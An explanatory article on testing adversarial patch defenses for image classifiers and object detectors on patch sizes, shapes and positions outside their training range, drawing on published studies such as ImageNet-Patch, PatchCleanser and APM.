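# How to Test Adversarial Patch Defenses on Patch Sizes, Shapes and Locations They Were Not Trained On

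## Patch attacks, patch defenses and what a test has to specify

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make a vision model give a wrong output. It may be a block of pixels pasted into a digital image or a printed sticker on a real object in front of a camera. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced a sticker meant to work in any scene. In the paper's demonstration, the image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table.

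Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. A patch attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any value but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker also chooses the patch's size, shape and location. Defense designers have to choose which of these patches to defend against, and very often they then test on similar ones. A good score on such a test doesn't show how well the defense handles a patch that is larger, shaped differently or placed elsewhere.

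### Applying and optimizing a patch

Let x be the image, p the content of the patch, and m a mask, an array of the same size as the image with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. The patched image is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the patch replaces it. Everything geometric about the attack sits in m: size, outline, position and, if the ones form several separate regions, the number of patches. The share of ones in m is the patch's image-relative area, that is, patch pixels divided by all pixels of the image the model receives. A patch of 50×50 pixels, the size that Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, chose for their set of ready-made patches, covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, or about 5%.

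Optimizing p is much like training a neural network, except that the model's weights stay put and the patch changes. The attacker starts from random pixels, pastes them into an image at a random position and rotation, runs the model, and computes a loss that measures how far the output is from the one the attacker wants. Because the mask formula is differentiable, the gradient of that loss gives a direction in which to alter each patch pixel. The attacker takes a small step that way, clips the pixels to valid values, and repeats with another image and another placement. Brown and colleagues write the goal as

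p* = argmax over p of E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the class the attacker wants, A applies a transformation t, such as a rotation, to the patch and pastes it into image x at location l, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. This averaging is usually called expectation over transformation.

A tester needs to know the ranges behind that average. Outside them, a patch may fail simply because nobody optimized it for those conditions, and the tester would then wrongly credit the defense. *Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an optimization that rotated the patch by up to 20° in either direction, scaled it to between 25% and 125% of its original size, and randomly varied its shear, brightness, contrast and noise. Brown and colleagues told readers who printed their sticker to keep it within 20° of upright.

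### Kinds of attack

The sticker on the table was a universal patch, one fixed pattern for all images. An attacker can also compute a new patch for each image, which is hard to do with printed patches but makes a much harsher test. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tried both on a model they had trained to resist patches, using the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The model got 8.8% of images wrong with no patch, 9.1% with a universal patch, and 45.1% when both the patch and its position were tailored to each image.

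Attacks on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, also differ in their aim. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns one chosen class, such as "toaster". An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, so the attacker maximizes the loss on the true label. Brown and colleagues note that a universal, targeted patch for a model the attacker cannot inspect must be considerably larger than a patch that only needs to cause some error on one image, at one position, in a known model. The patch size at which a defense fails therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack was used.

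Object detectors return a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built attacks of two types already in use against detectors. In a hiding attack, the detector misses an object that is there, such as a stop sign or a person carrying the patch. In an appearing attack, it reports an object of the attacker's choosing where there is only a patch. Researchers also attack detectors with adversarial textures, patterns that cover a whole garment. Textures are a separate threat from patches, though papers often test defenses against both.

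### Kinds of defense

The most direct defense is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that carry adversarial patches. In symbols, the trainer looks for

min over w of E[ max over (m, p) in S of L( f((1 − m)·x + m·p; w), y ) ]

where f is the model, w its weights, y the true label and L the loss. The inner maximum picks, for each training image, the patch that does the most damage. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even this patch does little. (Rao and colleagues add a second term for clean images, which make up half of each training batch.) In practice nobody finds the true maximum. Rao and colleagues settled for 25 gradient steps per patch.

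The trainer chooses S, the set of patches over which the formula takes the maximum. Rao and colleagues limited S to one 8×8 square on a 32×32 image, or 6.25% of its area, placed outside the central 10×10 pixels. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, allowed one rectangle anywhere in the image. On 224×224 photographs of faces, it measured 100×50 or 70×70 pixels, about a tenth of the area. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors with at most one patch in each object's bounding box and set the patch's side to a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal. They also capped the change to any patch pixel at 64/255 of the full range, so their S was narrower than a real attacker's options in both content and geometry.

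A patch outside S never enters the loss, so training does not directly teach the model to resist it. In one of Rao and colleagues' experiments on German traffic signs, a model trained with patches at a single fixed position had an error of 3.0% with the test patch at that position and 85.6% with it at random positions. Wu and colleagues, however, trained a face classifier only on rectangles, and it held up far better than conventionally hardened models against adversarial eyeglass frames, a shape it had never met. It also stayed highly robust to patches covering 20% of the image, twice the training area, although Rao and colleagues object that those were universal patches, the weaker kind. One cannot predict from the formula whether a given defense will resist patches outside S, so it has to be tested on them.

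A defense's training threat is the set of patches, positions, counts and attack methods used to build or tune it. A held-out threat is a patch condition used only to test the defense, not to build or tune it. Both terms also apply to defenses that don't change the model's weights.

Many patch defenses try to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the model. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, list the main approaches: LGS searches for steep changes between neighbouring pixels, Jedi searches for regions of high entropy, and SAC and NAPGuard are networks trained to outline or detect patches. Zhang and colleagues, whose own method thresholds the image at several spatial frequencies, point out that size can matter indirectly, because the same pattern falls in a different frequency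 band when its wearer walks away from the camera. Removal can also do harm. When Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed printed patches, a defense called PAD found and erased them but also tended to mistake people for patches.

A related group of defenses works inside the model. Patches tend to produce abnormal values in the model's intermediate layers, and methods such as FNC and APE smooth them out.

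A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch within a stated size, shape and count can change a given prediction. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gets this proof by covering parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it lies. It runs the classifier on a copy of the image under each mask, and if the labels disagree, it applies a second round of masks on top of the first. The proof holds when the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. In that case, a first-round mask that hides the patch gives the right label, which stays the same under every second mask, while a wrong label changes when a second mask hides the patch. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of test images against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

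The proof requires a large enough mask. In *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a mask of side M hides a square patch of side s only if the patch's centre falls in a window of side M − s, so the mask cannot hide a patch larger than itself. *CertMask* assumes a single rectangular patch of known size. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can certify images that may already carry a patch, but it also requires regions fixed in advance, by default one square. Xiang and colleagues analyse other rectangles and pairs of patches, but the defender has to prepare suitable masks beforehand. The defense may still work beyond the stated bound, but the guarantee no longer applies, and only testing with ordinary attacks can show whether it does.

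### Scoring an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of all patched test images that a classifier labels correctly. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right without a patch and 480 right with a patch on every image, its robust accuracy is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack works, and it depends on which cases are counted. If the 480 images classified correctly under attack are all among the 800 classified correctly without the patch, the patch caused errors on 320 of those 800, a success rate of 40%. Counting every wrong answer among the 1,000 images gives 52%, but that includes 200 images the classifier would have gotten wrong anyway. If the attack was targeted and 90 images were classified as the target class, the success rate is 9% by Pintor and colleagues' definition, which counts only the target label and divides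 by all test images. Because the same run can give all three figures, a success rate needs to be reported with which images are counted and whether any error counts as a success.

The number of tries also matters. Rao and colleagues attacked each image from 33 random starts and counted the model as wrong on that image if any attempt succeeded, which gives a lower robust accuracy than a single try would. For certified defenses, the measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the label is correct and the proof succeeds. Accuracy on those test images cannot fall below this figure under any attack within the stated bound.

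Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The usual rule divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover (intersection over union) and sets a minimum of 0.5. Two 100×100 boxes, one shifted sideways by 33 pixels, just pass. The evaluator then ranks all predicted boxes by confidence and, going down the list, plots precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under that curve is the average precision, AP@0.5. A hiding attack lowers it by reducing recall, and an appearing attack lowers it by adding confident false boxes. In tests by Li and colleagues, an undefended detector scored 96.2 out of 100 on photographs of pedestrians and 37.3 when the pedestrians wore an adversarial patch.

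### The choices behind every test

Any score of this kind rests on six decisions, whether or not the tester wrote them down.

| Choice | What to state | A published setting |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Patch size relative to the image or to the attacked object | Squares of 1, 2 and 3% of the image (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Shape | Outline and proportions | Rectangles in training, eyeglass frames in testing (Wu and colleagues) |
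| Position | Fixed, random or optimized, and any region left out | Anywhere outside the central 10×10 pixels (Rao and colleagues) |
| Count | Patches per image or per object | One, two or three patches (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Attack method | Aim, universal or per image, transformations, steps, restarts | 100 steps with 30 restarts plus 1,000 steps with 3 (Rao and colleagues) |
| Attacker's knowledge | Access to the model, to the defense, to both or to neither | Patch optimized on four models, tested on a fifth (Brown and colleagues) |

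The last row uses a transferred patch, optimized on some models and tested on another. In an adaptive attack, the opposite extreme, the attacker optimizes the patch with full knowledge of the defense. It also helps to test a control patch of plain grey or random noise that matches the adversarial patch in size, shape and position, because any patch hides part of the picture and that alone causes some errors.

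A test cell is one combination of area, shape, position rule, count and attack method. Four areas, three shapes, three position rules, two counts and two attack methods give 144 cells, and few papers test more than a handful. Papers also differ in which cells they test. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of detector defenses differed too much in their parameters, attack methods and patch placement to be compared fairly.

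## Testing with ready-made patches: what ImageNet-Patch measures

The easiest way to test a classifier against patches is to use ones that someone else has already optimized. ImageNet-Patch, a dataset that Pintor and colleagues released in 2022, contains ten patches, each pasted on the same 5,000 photographs. A tester downloads 4.5 GB of images, runs the model on them and tallies its predictions.

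Using ready-made patches saves computing time and removes a source of error. A tester who picks a poor step size or stops the optimization too early ends up with weak patches, which make the model look more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues gave both reasons for publishing the dataset. They called the evaluation "quick yet approximate" and meant it as a first check to pick out the defenses worth attacking more carefully.

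The evaluation is approximate because it uses transferred patches. Pintor and colleagues optimized the ten patches on three models, and a tester normally runs them on a different one. The fall in accuracy therefore depends both on how easily a patch can mislead the tested model and on how well these ten patches transfer to it. An ImageNet-Patch score is hard to interpret mainly because it combines these two effects.

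### Making the ten patches

Each patch has its own target class: soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock or cellular telephone. Pintor and colleagues optimized every patch jointly on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. All three are convolutional networks, whose layers build up their picture of an image by combining neighbouring pixels. The patch p for target class ŷ solves

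min over p of E[ Σₘ Σⱼ L( fₘ(A(p, xⱼ)), ŷ ) ]

where f₁ to f₃ are the three models, x₁ to x₂₀ are 20 photographs, A pastes the patch with a random rotation and shift, and the loss L is small when a model returns the target class. Summing over the models forces the optimizer to find a pattern that works on all three, in the hope that it will also work on a fourth.

The 20 photographs come from 20 different classes, none of them the target class, and do not overlap with the 5,000 test images. In each pass (epoch), the algorithm draws a new rotation and shift for each photograph, pastes the patch and computes the gradient for each of the three models. It then averages the 60 gradients and updates the patch once, with a learning rate of 1, and repeats this process for 5,000 epochs.

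That makes 300,000 gradient computations per patch. Repeating the recipe on a single new model would take 100,000 per patch, or a million for a set of ten. Running the model on the ready-made images takes 50,000 forward passes and no gradient computations.

Rotations go up to π/8 (22.5°) in either direction, and shifts go up to 68 pixels from the centre of the image along each axis. Pintor and colleagues followed Brown and colleagues' method, except that they did not vary the patch's scale. They pasted the finished patches on the test images with new random rotations and shifts from the same ranges. RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their resistance to attack, uses the same test images, so a tester can compare a model's ImageNet-Patch results with its RobustBench results.

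### What the dataset holds fixed

Each image has one patch, a 50×50 square that covers 4.98% of the 224×224 image. The patch's centre lies between pixels 44 and 180 on each axis (112 ± 68), so an unrotated patch stays between pixels 19 and 205. It never touches the outer 19 pixels on each side, a border that makes up 31% of the image (1 − (186/224)² = 0.31). A patch rotated by the maximum 22.5° about its centre reaches a little further, to about 11 pixels from the edge. Pintor and colleagues left out the edges to avoid cases where the patch sits too close to the boundary.

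ImageNet-Patch's 50,000 images all fall in a single test cell. They make the score for that cell precise, but the score doesn't show how well a defense handles a patch covering 2% or 10% of the image, a long thin patch, a pair of patches, or a patch in the corner.

A tester can also leave this cell by accident. The sample code that Pintor and colleagues published feeds the images to the model without resizing or cropping them, but many ImageNet pipelines enlarge an image to 256 pixels and then crop it to the central 224. Keeping that step enlarges the 50-pixel patch to 57 pixels, which covers 6.5% of the image, and may also crop part of it away. The sample code also stops after ten batches of five images, all with the banana patch. An accuracy of 50% measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the result is worth reporting only after the loop has run to the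 end for all ten targets.

### Scores on 127 models

Pintor and colleagues tested 127 ImageNet classifiers on the dataset and gave detailed figures for 15. The table shows six of these, with all values in percent. Targeted success is the share of all patched images that the model labels as the target class.

| Model | What sets it apart | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
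| ResNet18 | Used to make the patches | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
| GoogLeNet | Standard training | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | Standard training | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |
| Engstrom ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 62.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Zhang model | Built to resist common image changes | 56.6 | 19.1 | 9.3 |
| Yalniz model (b) | Much more training data | 83.8 | 77.4 | 0.8 |

ResNet18 and GoogLeNet have the same clean accuracy, but the patches lower ResNet18's accuracy by 40.8 points and GoogLeNet's by only 22.8. This is probably because the patches were optimized on ResNet18 but not on GoogLeNet. Two networks can differ for other reasons, but the pattern holds across all 15. Targeted success is at least 25.6% on the three models used in the optimization and at most 10.6% on the other twelve. So even among convolutional networks, the patches are much less effective on models they were not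 optimized on.

Testers who report only a model's top prediction miss part of a patch's effect. GoogLeNet's top prediction is the target class on only 9.0% of images, but the target is among its ten most likely classes on 48.2%. If the patches had no effect, that share would be around 1%, since the top ten are 1% of the 1,000 classes.

The Engstrom model, a ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues had trained to withstand tiny changes spread over the whole image, almost never returns the target class, but it still loses 13 points of accuracy. The patches' success rate of 0.5% is close to the floor of about 0.1%, which even a useless patch would score because the count includes the few test images that really show the target object. Pintor and colleagues concluded that the patches do cause such models to make errors, though not the ones the attacker wants, and that their accuracy drop resembles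 that of standard models. In their own figures, however, the drop is somewhat smaller for the three adversarially trained models (13 to 15.5 points) than for the three standard ones (20 to 28 points).

On robust accuracy alone, though, the undefended MobileNet scores higher than the Engstrom model, 54.1% to 49.5%, because its clean accuracy is higher. The Yalniz model, which also has no defense against patches, scores well above both. A model's rank by robust accuracy therefore depends largely on its clean accuracy.

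Pintor and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against clean accuracy for all 127 models, once with the adversarial patches and once with random ones. With random patches the correlation was 0.99, so a model's clean accuracy predicts its accuracy under a random patch almost exactly. With the adversarial patches the correlation fell to 0.85. Adversarially trained models lay above the fitted line, which means they kept more accuracy than their clean scores would predict. A model's height above that line is a better measure of its resistance to these patches than its robust accuracy is.

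The random baseline may use far fewer models than the adversarial plot. The p-value reported with the 0.99 correlation, 3.7×10⁻⁷, is roughly what nine models would produce. This is only a hint, because other p-values in the same plots don't fit their correlations either, but a tester who wants to rely on the baseline should rerun it.

None of the 127 models appears to have been trained on adversarial patches. Pintor and colleagues sort them into standard models, adversarially trained models, models with special data augmentation and models with more training data, and don't describe any of these groups as patch-trained. The published results show how far general-purpose robustness carries over to patches, but not whether a defense built for one kind of patch works on another. A tester can use the dataset to measure that, but has to supply a patch-trained model and make sure that 50×50 squares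 were not among the patches it was trained on.

Pintor and colleagues also ran a small physical test. They printed the ten patches and photographed each one on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon in three positions, for a total of 90 photographs. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 28.9% and the Engstrom model's from 33.3% to 22.2%, while the Yalniz model stayed at 100%. The patches therefore keep some of their effect when printed. But with only three objects, a model that cannot recognize one of them even without a patch loses up to a third of its score, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking models.

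### The same patches on vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, often of 16×16 pixels, and exchanges information between all of them through a mechanism called attention. The 15 models in the detailed comparison included no well-known vision transformers. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested two, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, together with eight convolutional networks. They applied the ten patches unchanged to 5,000 images from ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Clean scores on this subset differ from those above (ResNet-18 gets 76.08% instead of 69.7%), so the two sets of results should not go into one ranking.

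| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Points lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.62 | 8.38 | 56.2 | 26.26 |
| SqueezeNet | 66.62 | 10.45 | 56.2 | 58.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.08 | 29.78 | 46.3 | 46.11 |
| Xception | 74.94 | 38.88 | 36.1 | 8.33 |
| VGG-16 | 78.30 | 46.45 | 31.9 | 11.74 |
| GoogLeNet | 76.46 | 47.39 | 29.1 | 10.93 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.06 | 51.62 | 26.4 | 4.49 |
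| ResNet-50 | 82.70 | 60.85 | 21.9 | 7.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10 | 82.68 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.74 | 83.71 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Kumar and Agarwal read the last two rows as a sign that models with global attention are more robust, "although not ready for the real world". But the losses also shrink as the models become less similar to the three that Pintor and colleagues used to make the patches. Those three lose 46 to 56 points, the other convolutional networks lose 22 to 36, and the transformers lose about 2. Poor transfer alone would produce this order, even if transformers were as easy to fool as ResNet-18.

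Two papers give good reason to suspect poor transfer. *Patch-Fool* (2022) cites earlier work by Mahmood and colleagues in which adversarial examples did not readily transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. It also disputes the common belief that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, because that belief rests on attacks that had not been adapted to transformers. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) rejected universal patches and attacks without access to the model as too weak for its purpose, because they hardly ever fooled a model when confined to a single tile, about 0.5% of the image. Attacks that used the model's own gradients did fool models at that size.

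In tests by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) in *PatchBlock*, patches made with access to the model cut the accuracy of an undefended vision transformer from 83.85% to 0.0%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 79.45% to 3.0%. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reverse the architectural argument in *STRAP-ViT*. They write that transformers are particularly susceptible because every tile can attend to every other, so one high-contrast patch can draw attention from the whole image.

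These results don't settle how ViT-B/16 would fare against a well-made patch of 4.98%. The *PatchBlock* result does not come from a repeat of the 2026 test with the same patch size, positions and images. *Vision Transformers* reports a fall from 99.4% to 33.4% for one ViT-B/16 after optimizing the patch on that model, but its task had only two classes, person and no person, and its patches were scaled to between 30% and 60% of the image size. The paper describes transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but only the attack method was transferred, and the patches were new. These experiments show that a patch can defeat an undefended transformer. They make robustness a doubtful explanation for a loss of 2.4 points, but don't rule it out at this patch size.

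### Telling poor transfer from robustness

To test whether ViT-B/16 is robust or the original patches just transferred badly, one can optimize ten new patches on ViT-B/16 itself, with the same size, targets, rotations and shifts, and paste them on the same images. If accuracy falls to near ResNet-18's 30%, the original patches transferred badly. If it stays near 82% after a thorough attack with several step sizes and random starts, the case for robustness is much stronger. For a defended model, the new patches have to come from an adaptive attack.

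Short of that, a tester can learn a lot from simpler checks, starting with a control patch of random noise in the same places. If noise also lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 2.4 points, the adversarial content of the patches had no measurable effect, and the test doesn't show how the model handles an effective patch.

Another result lacks the same control. Kumar and Agarwal ran the patches on five object detectors and found that mean average precision (AP averaged over all object classes) fell by 3.0 to 4.4 points. They took this as evidence that the patches transfer from classification to detection. They may be right, but a grey square that hides part of an object also lowers a detector's score, and they didn't test one for comparison.

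Another easy check is to see where the target class ranks among the model's predictions, as with GoogLeNet. If the share of images with the target in the top ten rose from 1% to 20%, that would show that the patches affect the model, but too weakly to change its top prediction. A stronger patch of the same kind might succeed.

Kumar and Agarwal also added three kinds of random noise to the patched images, and ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 82.68% to between 62.84% and 68.23%. They argue that tests with patches alone understate the danger. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because noise lowers accuracy by itself and their tables have no results for noise without a patch. The attack success rate is better evidence, because noise alone would hardly make a model predict "banana" or "sock" that often. It rose from 7.04% to as much as 30.34% on ResNet-50, and from 0.71% to as much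 as 5.70% on ViT-B/16. The patches seem to have a slight effect even on the transformer, which shows only when the rest of the image is harder to recognize.

It is also useful to include ResNet18 in every run, because it should score about 29% on the released images. If it scores 60%, the image pipeline is probably wrong, and a good result for the defended model in the same run is not evidence that the defense works.

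The most useful comparison for a defense is with the same model when the defense is switched off. On ViT-B/16 the patches lower accuracy by only 2.42 points, so even a perfect defense would score nearly the same as no defense. On ResNet-18 they lower it by 46.3 points, so a defense that works on these patches will clearly raise accuracy. A tester who can choose the base model should pick one on which the patches cause a large drop in accuracy.

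A low score on ImageNet-Patch is easier to interpret than a high one, because the score is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the worst patches with the same size and range of placements as the dataset's. If a defended model gets 35% of the images right, an attacker who knows the model can do at least that much damage by using the published patches, and will usually do more. If the model scores 80%, its worst-case accuracy could be 78% or 5%, and this test can't show which.

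### How later users report their scores

The meaning of "attack success" has changed as different researchers have used the patches. Kumar and Agarwal report a success rate of 46.11% for ResNet-18, although the patch made the model misclassify at least 61% of the images it had classified correctly without it. Their success rates, like those of Pintor and colleagues, must therefore count only predictions that match the target class.

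In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) paste the same ten patches, without rotation, at a dense grid of positions. They count an attack as successful if the model misclassifies an image that it gets right without a patch. With the "plate" patch at random positions, they report a success rate of 39% on ResNet-50. The table above gives 7.04% for the same architecture, averaged over all ten patches. Most of the gap probably comes from the counting rule rather than from a stronger attack.

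Most of the limits that Pintor and colleagues name concern the attack. Attacking the tested model directly gives a more accurate result, the patches cover ten target classes out of 1,000, and all of them were made with one method, that of Brown and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues suggest using the patches as a starting point for further optimization, which might save an attacker some of the 5,000 epochs. This would also be a sensible second step for a tester, since it fits the transferred patch to the model.

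They also complain that defenses "are becoming too specific to current benchmarks" and fail when the attack changes slightly. A defense can easily become too specific to a fixed set of ten public patches, since anyone can download them. Kumar and Agarwal have already trained patch detectors on one of the ten at a time to see whether the detectors would recognize the other nine. Once a developer has used the ten patches to choose a threshold or decide between two versions of a defense, the patches are part of that defense's training threat, and a good score on them no longer counts as a result on unseen patches.

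## Deciding what counts as an unseen patch

Papers on patch defenses often report good results on "unseen" patches, but the term can mean anything from a familiar pattern on a new photograph to a patch whose size, shape and generation method all differ from those in training. The table lists the main possibilities, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What is new in the test | What stays the same | What a good score shows |
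|---|---|---|
| Images | The patch itself | The defense recognizes this patch on other backgrounds |
| Patch pixels | Optimizer, size, shape, position | It has learned something that this optimizer's patches have in common |
| Attack method | Size, shape, position | It does not depend on the habits of one optimizer |
| Size, shape or position inside the trained range | Attack method | It can fill gaps between conditions it has met |
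| Size, shape or position outside the trained range | Attack method | It works beyond the conditions it has met |
| Several of these at once | Little or nothing | It may cope with an attacker who ignores the defender's choices |

The standard machine learning practice of testing on held-out images proves little about a patch defense, because attackers don't have to reuse the patch it was trained on. For most defenses, the ten ImageNet-Patch squares are a stronger test because their pixels are new, although their size and shape may have appeared in training.

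A tester has to work out the range covered in training separately for area, shape, position and number of patches. If training used squares covering 2% and 6% of the image, then 4% lies inside the range and 10% outside it. Shapes are harder to order. Rectangles can be ranked by their proportions, but there is no natural scale that includes both a square and the outline of a dog.

### Changing one condition at a time

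In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) varied the patch's location, size and shape one at a time. Their defense puts a small network in front of an object detector to mask out patches. They trained it on photographs of pedestrians, each wearing a square patch 80% as wide as the person and placed at mid-height. They then generated new patches with full access to the defense. Mean average precision was 88.6 under the training conditions, 81.7 with the patch at the bottom of the person's bounding box, 82.5 with a patch 50% smaller, 82.3 with one 12.5% larger, and 81.0 with a 2:1 rectangle.

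Training used only one size, shape and position, so all four changes fall outside the trained range, and each lowers APM's score by 6 to 8 points. Chiang and colleagues did not combine the changes, so a small rectangle at the bottom of the box might lower the score by 8 points or by 25. They note that APM still beats the other defenses they tried, but the scores for those defenses come from the original squares at mid-height. Comparing defenses on unseen patches requires running them all on the same ones.

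The training threat also includes the number of optimization steps used to make the patches. Chiang and colleagues trained an ordinary detector, without the masking network, on patches made in 30 steps. It scored 90.1 against patches made in 10 steps, 77.8 at 30 steps and 48.6 at 100, while APM scored 88.3 at 100. When they trained the ordinary detector on 80-step patches, it scored 97.6 at 100 steps and 67.2 at 200. A tester who stops near the number of steps used in training would miss these drops.

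That 97.6 is also suspicious because the same detector scored only 84.0 on images without patches. Chiang and colleagues saw a similar oddity with patches of random noise, and they suspect that the detector treated the patch as a sign of a person, since every person in training wore one. Testing with some patches on walls and some people without patches would expose such a shortcut.

A defense's score can fall under a new condition because the defense was not trained on that condition, or because the condition is harder for any defense. APM's score fell by 6 points on smaller patches, even though a smaller patch gives the attacker fewer pixels to work with, which suggests that the cause was unfamiliarity. With the larger patch, either explanation is possible.

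Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They worked with attacks that distort the whole image, such as adversarial fog and snow, and scored a model's robustness to each attack A as

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Here ε₁ to ε₆ are six strengths of the attack, Acc is the tested model's accuracy, and ATA is the best accuracy reached by a model trained on attack A itself. A score of 50 means the tested model has half the accuracy that training on attack A would have given. For patches, a tester can train a second copy of the defense with the held-out condition included and compare the two copies. This requires an extra training run per condition, so it makes sense only for the few conditions that matter most.

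Kang and colleagues also showed that choosing a model by its score on familiar attacks can mean choosing the one that generalizes worse. They trained models against small changes to every pixel, using a stronger attack for each successive model. Between two of these models, the score on the familiar attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the average over six attacks kept out of training fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

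### Tuning on the test conditions

A patch size, shape or location no longer counts as unseen if the defense was trained or tuned on it. Giving the defense a list of patch sizes to expect also counts as tuning.

SAC, the patch-removal defense presented in *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), is an explicit example of this. Liu and colleagues trained a network to outline patches, using 55,000 images with 100×100-pixel patches. The outline may have gaps, so a further step completes it. For each candidate side length s, SAC finds every s×s square that differs from the outline in at most γs² pixels, where γ is a tolerance, and blacks them all out. If the true patch has one of the candidate sizes and the outline is close enough, the mask is certain to cover the patch.

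For the COCO dataset of everyday photographs, Liu and colleagues gave SAC candidate patch sizes of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. None of the 55,000 images contained a 50-pixel patch, but SAC already had that size as a candidate. Fairer tests would use a 60-pixel patch inside the range and a 150-pixel patch outside it.

Choosing the version that scores best on a test patch inflates the reported score, even when the developer learns nothing about the patch. Suppose ten versions of a defense would all average 60 AP on unseen patches, and their scores on any single patch scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the ten on one patch will score about 68 on average, because the highest of ten normal draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The same version will still average 60 on other unseen patches.

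The remedy is to divide the patch conditions into three groups: some for training, some for tuning, and some that the developer runs only once, after finalizing every setting. Kang and colleagues reserved their six attacks for testing in this way. They advise against training on those six but encourage training on other attacks.

They also define an unforeseen attack as one unknown to the defense's designer, which is a stricter standard than absence from the training data. An attack that the designer has read about cannot meet it. A tester can come close by freezing the defense before choosing new sizes, shapes and positions, preferably without the designer's involvement.

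### Training on one patch and testing on nine

Kumar and Agarwal changed only the pixels of the patch. Their task was to decide whether an image contains a patch. They pasted each of the ten ImageNet-Patch patches on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. A pretrained network, either the convolutional VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT), turned each image into a list of features, and a simple classifier then learned to separate clean images from patched ones.

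For the seen test, they trained on 60% of the images with one patch and tested on the other 40% with the same patch. For the unseen test, they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. They repeated this with each of the ten patches as the training patch. The table shows average accuracies in percent for a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent.

| Features | Photographs | Same patch, new images | Nine other patches |
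|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | COCO | 97.8 | 71.2 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 97.9 | 69.3 |
| ViT | COCO | 96.8 | 79.9 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 96.5 | 76.9 |

VGG16 features with a different classifier, AdaBoost, reached 99% accuracy on the familiar patch, the best result of all. But AdaBoost was also among the classifiers whose accuracy fell most on the other nine patches. In the detailed results for unseen patches, accuracy ranged from 55% to 86%. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect accuracy on familiar patches "can provide a false sense of security".

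The lowest accuracy figures are worse than they look, because guessing gives 50% if half the test images are clean. On such a test set, a patch detector with 57% overall accuracy that recognizes 98% of the clean images finds only about 16% of the patches.

The results depended heavily on the choice of training patch. On COCO, the linear classifier with VGG16 features averaged 80% on the other nine patches when trained on one of the ten, and 59% when trained on another. For a single training patch, the standard deviation of the results was between 5 and 18 points. A test that holds out just one patch can therefore give very different results, even when size, shape and optimizer stay the same.

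Kumar and Agarwal recommend ViT features with the linear classifier because that pair did best on the unseen patches. Since those patches guided the choice, they were no longer strictly held out. The bias is probably small here, because the gap between ViT and VGG16 is wide and appears on both sets of photographs. It is larger in their later comparisons, where they train only on the patch that had generalized best and reach 85% on the others. A defender cannot know in advance which training patch will generalize best, so the averages of 77% to 80% are the better estimate. A tester with ten patches could train on one, use four to choose the classifier and report the result on the remaining five.

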